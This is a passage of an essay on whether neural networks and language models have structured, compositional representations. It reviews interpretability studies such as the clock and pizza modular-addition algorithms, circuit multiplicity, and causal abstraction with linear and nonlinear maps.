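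Accuracy was well above this level in eleven of the twelve cases with lists of letters. The exception was a transformer that took letters from alternate ends. Accuracy was also above this level for the full stops in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues checked the method on networks whose structure they had designed. It predicted left-out combinations when the network combined fillers and roles systematically, but not otherwise.

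The arithmetic failure might be due to noise, a possibility McCoy and colleagues allow for in general. GPT-OSS could also have partly separate codes for numbers in different positions, which would be practical with only the 19 whole numbers from −9 to 9 to encode. If so, its representations of numbers would be closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent" than its representations of nouns are.

When the test succeeds, it supports the constituent claim in the form the John and Mary example requires, because the same representation of a noun contributes to the code whether the noun is subject or object. Together with the edits, it also supports the shared-state claim. The inventory claim remains unsupported, because the researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves. A role they call "subject" might be two roles in the network, or a blend of several.

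McCoy and colleagues withheld the combinations only from their own analysis. The networks had trained on lists with C in third place, and the language models had presumably been trained on nearly all the nouns as both subjects and objects. So the test shows that the representations of familiar combinations are systematic, but a network with such representations could still fail on a combination that is new to it. Their example is word2vec, which stores one vector per word. Earlier researchers reported that its vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, was close to its vector for *queen*. But word2vec is only a look-up table, so training would not have placed the vector for *queen* there if the word had never occurred in the training text. Networks may likewise develop systematic representations only for what they have been trained on. This could explain why earlier networks trained on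 *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

### Tracing the steps

Two studies from 2025 look at what networks do with the parts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how language models continue patterns such as ABA, in which the first and third items match whatever they are. They describe three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions:

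- In the early layers, some heads convert each item into an abstract variable based on how it relates to the others, so that the first and third items both become A.
- In the middle layers, other heads predict which variable comes next.
- In the later layers, a third set retrieves the item that this variable stands for.

If the same heads do this for any items, the model has a procedure that responds to form, as the operation claim requires. The list of left-out nouns couldn't show that the model had such a procedure. But the evidence comes from short patterns of matching and non-matching items, which need only very simple variables.

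In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs that assign values to variables. For example, a program might set *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, and the network had to give the value of *c*. This required following chains of up to four steps and ignoring irrelevant chains. During training, the network first guessed among numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains. Interventions showed that it used its vectors as an addressable memory and that particular attention heads moved values between positions.

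A test with only programs on which the shortcut works would have missed the change from the second phase to the third. The final method supports the operation claim for this network, which learned only from such programs. A transformer can therefore learn variable binding without a built-in mechanism for it, but large language models may not do it the same way.

### Representing a structure and having one

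A representation can be about something structured without having that structure itself. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, illustrates this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A program that stores a graph can add a line between two points, automatically adding the points if they are missing. A picture of the graph contains the same information but doesn't support such operations. For Klein, the format of a representation depends on which operations it supports and what those operations preserve. A language model must represent facts about grammar somehow, since it writes grammatical sentences, but it doesn't follow that its representations have grammatical structure.

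He argues that they probably don't, because of how transformers work. Without a mask that prevents tokens from receiving information from later ones, shuffling a transformer's vectors would only shuffle its outputs in the same way. Word order would then matter only through the position information included in each vector. The mask gives the tokens an order, but Klein thinks it also makes anything richer than a list hard to build. In "To fish, you need a rod", *fish* is a verb, while in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. The words that show which it is come later, so they can't change the vector for *fish*. Since human language seems to need trees or something like them, Klein concludes that transformers process language differently from people.

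Klein admits a gap in this argument, which is that a later position could represent the whole structure so far, but he sees no obvious way for a transformer to achieve this. The results for GPT-OSS suggest that it does something like this. In the scheme that fitted best, each vector encodes the earlier words along with their roles, and moving an adjective required changes at many positions. The vectors at the full stops are better evidence for Klein, since they seem to record mainly word order. He archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with. He also limited it to very simple language models, so GPT-OSS may not be a fair test of his argument.

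Klein's way of telling formats apart is still useful for judging the edits. If researchers can replace one part of a representation and the network then treats the result as it would treat the corresponding sentence, the representation supports at least one of the operations that a structured format should. But Klein's standard requires evidence that the network itself, rather than the researchers, adds, moves or replaces parts while it works. The memory that Wu, Geiger and Millière describe comes closer to meeting that standard than the edits do.

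### From structure to inference

Even a network with fully structured representations might not reason with them. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. One thought can lead to another just because the two have often occurred together, as *Paris* brings *France* to mind, and this can happen however structured the thoughts are. Suppose it was raining when Ann heard that John loves Mary, and each thought now reminds her of the other. Both thoughts have parts, but those parts play no role in leading her from one thought to the other.

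Gottlieb and colleagues contrast this with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory of inference. On that theory, a step from one thought to another is an inference only if it follows a rule built into the mind and the rule applies to the thoughts because of their structure. Inference therefore requires both the operation claim and the constituent claim.

Their own argument doesn't depend on that theory. They propose that a step is associative if only the methods that change associations, and not reasons, can change it directly. Someone who became ill after eating a certain fish may feel sick at its smell even when she knows that the fish wasn't to blame. They argue that further training on text works like repeatedly ringing a bell without bringing the food that used to follow, and that training on human ratings works like attaching a reward or punishment. Chatting with a model looks more like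 giving it reasons, and they grant that a model doesn't look much like an associative learner when it sees 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then pairs 4 with 9. But they think that a reason can influence a thinker only if she believes it, and that a model doesn't acquire beliefs from a chat, because its parameters stay fixed.

The last step is the weakest, because a person can reason from a supposition that she doesn't believe and will soon forget. What matters then is whether her conclusion depends on the supposition's structure. The edits to GPT-OSS bear on that question because they alter a temporary representation without changing the parameters. When the edits change which word fills which role, the answer changes appropriately, which would be surprising if the structure had as little effect on the answer as it does in Ann's case.

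They don't show that one rule covers all the cases of a given form, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory requires. GPT-OSS might instead have many narrower procedures that each respond to structure for a limited range of words. Researchers could test this with its logic problems by finding the activity that makes GPT-OSS accept a conclusion of the form "No A are B" for one set of terms, disabling it, and checking whether the model loses the same inference for terms of every other kind.

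## When several structures fit the same network

Full access to a network gives researchers far better evidence than psychologists have. The question of identifiability is whether the available evidence could single out one description of the network's structure among its rivals.

Identifiability can fail in two ways. Two networks may give the same answers by different algorithms, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which algorithm each uses. Anderson described this problem for people, and looking inside the networks may solve it. But several descriptions may also fit a single network equally well, even when all its activations are known. This second problem is closer to Quine's challenge about rival grammars.

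### Adding on a clock face

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and argued that the transformers used two different algorithms. Both algorithms begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30 degrees further around than the last, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300.

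The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, adds the angles. Here 300 + 90 is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which line through the centre it lies on, without multiplying the inputs. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is also at 15 degrees but further out, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees. All three midpoints lie on the same line, and all three sums come to 1. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1, since twice 15 is 30 and twice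 195 is 390, which is a full turn past 30.

This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair sums to 2 modulo 12 and the second to 4.

Both algorithms give each possible answer *c* a score and choose the answer with the highest. On the 12-hour clock the scores are:

```
clock:  cos(30° × (a + b − c))
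pizza:  |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))
```

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles that put the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A pizza network can therefore be as accurate as a clock network, and its answers alone won't show which algorithm it uses.

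Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. In the first, they compared how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs the same distance apart with how much it varied among all pairs. The result is near 0 if distance explains almost all the variation. It was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another. In the second, they compared how a score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The two responses should match if the network only adds the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99 per cent for the first network and 33 per cent for the second.

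The first network had fixed attention that could only add its inputs, so it makes sense that it learned the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed on pairs of inputs that were particular distances apart, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

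### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one scheme, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a large problem about remainders into several small ones. For example, 7 + 10 is 17, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 5, so 7 + 10 equals 5 modulo 12.

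Because 59 is prime, it can't be split up this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version instead. Each group of neurons responds to a range of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all the groups. The researchers compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

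The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer of neurons after attention, they found the same disc of midpoints in supposed clock networks as in pizza networks. The activity of the supposed clock networks also depended on the distance between the inputs, which was meant to be the distinguishing feature of pizza networks.

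Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side. This design keeps the two points separate, so its representations form the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two points' coordinates turns this surface into the disc, so they treat the disc as a simplified version of the same structure.

This is good evidence that the 2023 paper overstated the difference between its two networks. But the networks scored very differently on both tests, so they are not doing exactly the same thing. Whether the difference amounts to a second algorithm is still debatable.

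An apparent difference can also come from the researcher's choice of coordinates. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime had found no simple wave pattern like the one in addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to how researchers had ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If researchers order the numbers by these exponents of 3, multiplication becomes addition and the wave pattern can appear.

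Networks can also reach the same answers by really different algorithms, and looking inside can show which one a network uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by doing ordinary addition and then converting the sum to a month. To find the month five months after October, it would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to 3, for March. Small networks trained on modular addition get the answer without this intermediate sum.

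### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the second kind of failure, in which many descriptions fit the same network. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

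Researchers often find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A circuit is a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

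A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If activity above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes "and".

The other strategy is to begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A network could compute exclusive-or as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". When Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed the standard test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

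As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but not to one. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

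This is a problem for the inventory claim in particular. The *wudsy* experiments left it uncertain which connectives people have as primitives, but they measured only people's answers. Méloux and colleagues could inspect the whole network and still couldn't tell which gates it used.

Still, the numbers are large partly because the circuit test is easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either node is on. A works as a circuit by itself, and so does B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. But when the input is on, switching off A turns off the output in the circuit containing only A, while in the full network B keeps the output on. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts what happens when either is switched off. Testing parts one at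 a time can therefore rule out descriptions that pass a test of the final answer.

Results from small networks may also exaggerate how often several structures fit the same large network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

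According to Méloux and colleagues, several incompatible explanations may serve equally well if researchers only want to predict or control a network. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues think researchers who want the one true explanation need stricter standards, and that choosing the simplest circuit won't be enough.

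### Swapping parts of a computation

The test that the 159 matches passed comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. For two-digit addition, for example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds the ones, adds the tens and tracks whether to carry a one.

1. Choose a map that reads the algorithm's variables, such as the carry, from the network's activations.
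2. Give the network a base problem, such as 27 + 64, which has a carry, and a source problem, such as 18 + 11, which doesn't.
3. Replace the part of the base activations that represents the carry with the corresponding part from the source, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. Without its carry, 27 + 64 comes out as 81 instead of 91.
5. Repeat with many pairs of problems and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

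Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of matches. A high score, unlike a successful probe, seems to show that the network uses the information.

The score depends on which maps researchers allow in the first step. The strictest maps assign each variable to its own neurons. Linear maps also allow weighted sums of neurons, like the sum of units 3 and 4 that identified the lover in the four-unit code. Nonlinear maps can combine activations in more complicated ways, and the theory does not rule them out.

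Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
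- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map itself can supply the values the algorithm would compute. Every input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and look up the correct carry. After the swap, it can look up activations that make the network give the required answer. A perfect score then shows only that the network had different activations for different inputs and could produce each of the answers. Anderson's construction for mental images relied on a similar condition.

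Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to name Juana. The algorithm's one variable records whether the second sentence begins with the first name or the second. Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map to fit this algorithm to models with random, untrained connections, and got perfect scores. For a task about whether pairs of items match, they got over 80 per cent with an untrained network. An untrained network has learned no algorithm for either task, so these scores must come mostly from the maps.

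### What restrictions on maps can do

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose with the model's performance. Using this remedy means assuming that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. A linear map could miss such structure.

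Linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". A simplified network shows how a map can make this rule seem to work. In this network, *g* is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and *n* is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The network uses only *n* to choose a verb. A linear map can describe the same state by *g* and *n* − *g*. For "the man", *g* is −1 and *n* − *g* is 0. If we replace *g* with the 1 from "the woman" and keep *n* − *g* at 0, *n* becomes 1 and the network writes "are". The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, but the map created the connection.

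They found the same kind of false connection in a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found it for a more plausible variable, the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the supposed carry changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But deleting the two dimensions that contained it lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The rest of the model may have compensated, but this is still fairly strong evidence that the model wasn't relying on those dimensions. The map could also use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

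A second remedy is to test the map on cases left out when fitting it. This guards against maps that have memorised the training cases, but only if the left-out cases differ from them in a relevant way. In the experiment with names, the nonlinear map failed when tested on entirely new names. But the false connection between gender and verbs worked on held-out sentences, because these were the same kind of sentence used to fit the map. The tensor product findings of 2026 come from a harder test, in which the restricted map also had to predict combinations missing from the analysis.

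Neither remedy identifies a complete inventory. In the four-unit code, linear maps can recover the lover and the beloved. But units 3 and 4 also fit another description, in which unit 3 is active only when someone loves themselves, unit 4 is active only when someone loves the other person, and the sign of the active unit shows who the lover is. Interventions favour the description in terms of lover and beloved, because replacing the lover always produces the code for one of the four thoughts. Copying unit 3 from "John loves John" into "John loves Mary" makes both units active, which is not the code for any of the four. However, no swap can distinguish *loves* from *is loved by*, because those descriptions differ only in their names for the same two positions.

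### Errors and agreement between methods

Predicting a network's mistakes is a harder test than predicting its correct answers, because algorithms that give the same correct answers often make different mistakes. The pizza formula passed this test when it predicted which sums a network with only one circle would get wrong. The test assumes that the mistakes come from the algorithm and not from unrelated noise. It is also hard to apply to a network that makes few mistakes. Researchers can damage the network to produce more, but the damaged network may work differently.

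Researchers also need a score that is higher for the right circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a standard measure of faithfulness can give a higher score to a circuit that reproduces the intact network's behaviour less well than another of the same size. So it is safer to directly compare a circuit's answers with the network's, including the wrong ones.

Correctly predicting a network's errors can identify its algorithm without settling how to describe the algorithm's steps. One person could say that the pizza network averages two points and another that it adds them and halves the result, and both would predict the same mistakes. A prediction can also be right while leaving a step unexplained. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the later neurons double the angle, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) had to examine separately how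 the neurons do it.

A final remedy is to accept a structure only if several methods find it, which works best if the methods have different weaknesses. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, swapping and deletion gave conflicting results, which was a useful warning. Two methods that relied on the same linear map might have agreed and both been wrong.

Agreement between explanations may be hard to get. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers could reasonably make differently when looking for circuits, and the explanations changed. The circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, so the explanations were not just different descriptions of the same circuit.

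Even when all the methods agree, they may support only a family of equivalent descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, so one circuit can have both a coarse and a detailed interpretation. Even the full circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies when the match between concepts and parts of a network holds after a change of coordinates. A match that still holds is more likely to be a fact about the network than one that depends on the researcher's coordinates.

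Full access to a network can sometimes further narrow the set of structures that fit it. Suppose the network has separate patterns for *loves* and *is loved by*. If deleting the first prevents the second from forming in a later layer, but deleting the second leaves the first intact, that would be evidence that the network builds *is loved by* from *loves*. But if the network has only one pattern for the relation, there may be no fact about whether that pattern represents *loves* or *is loved by*.
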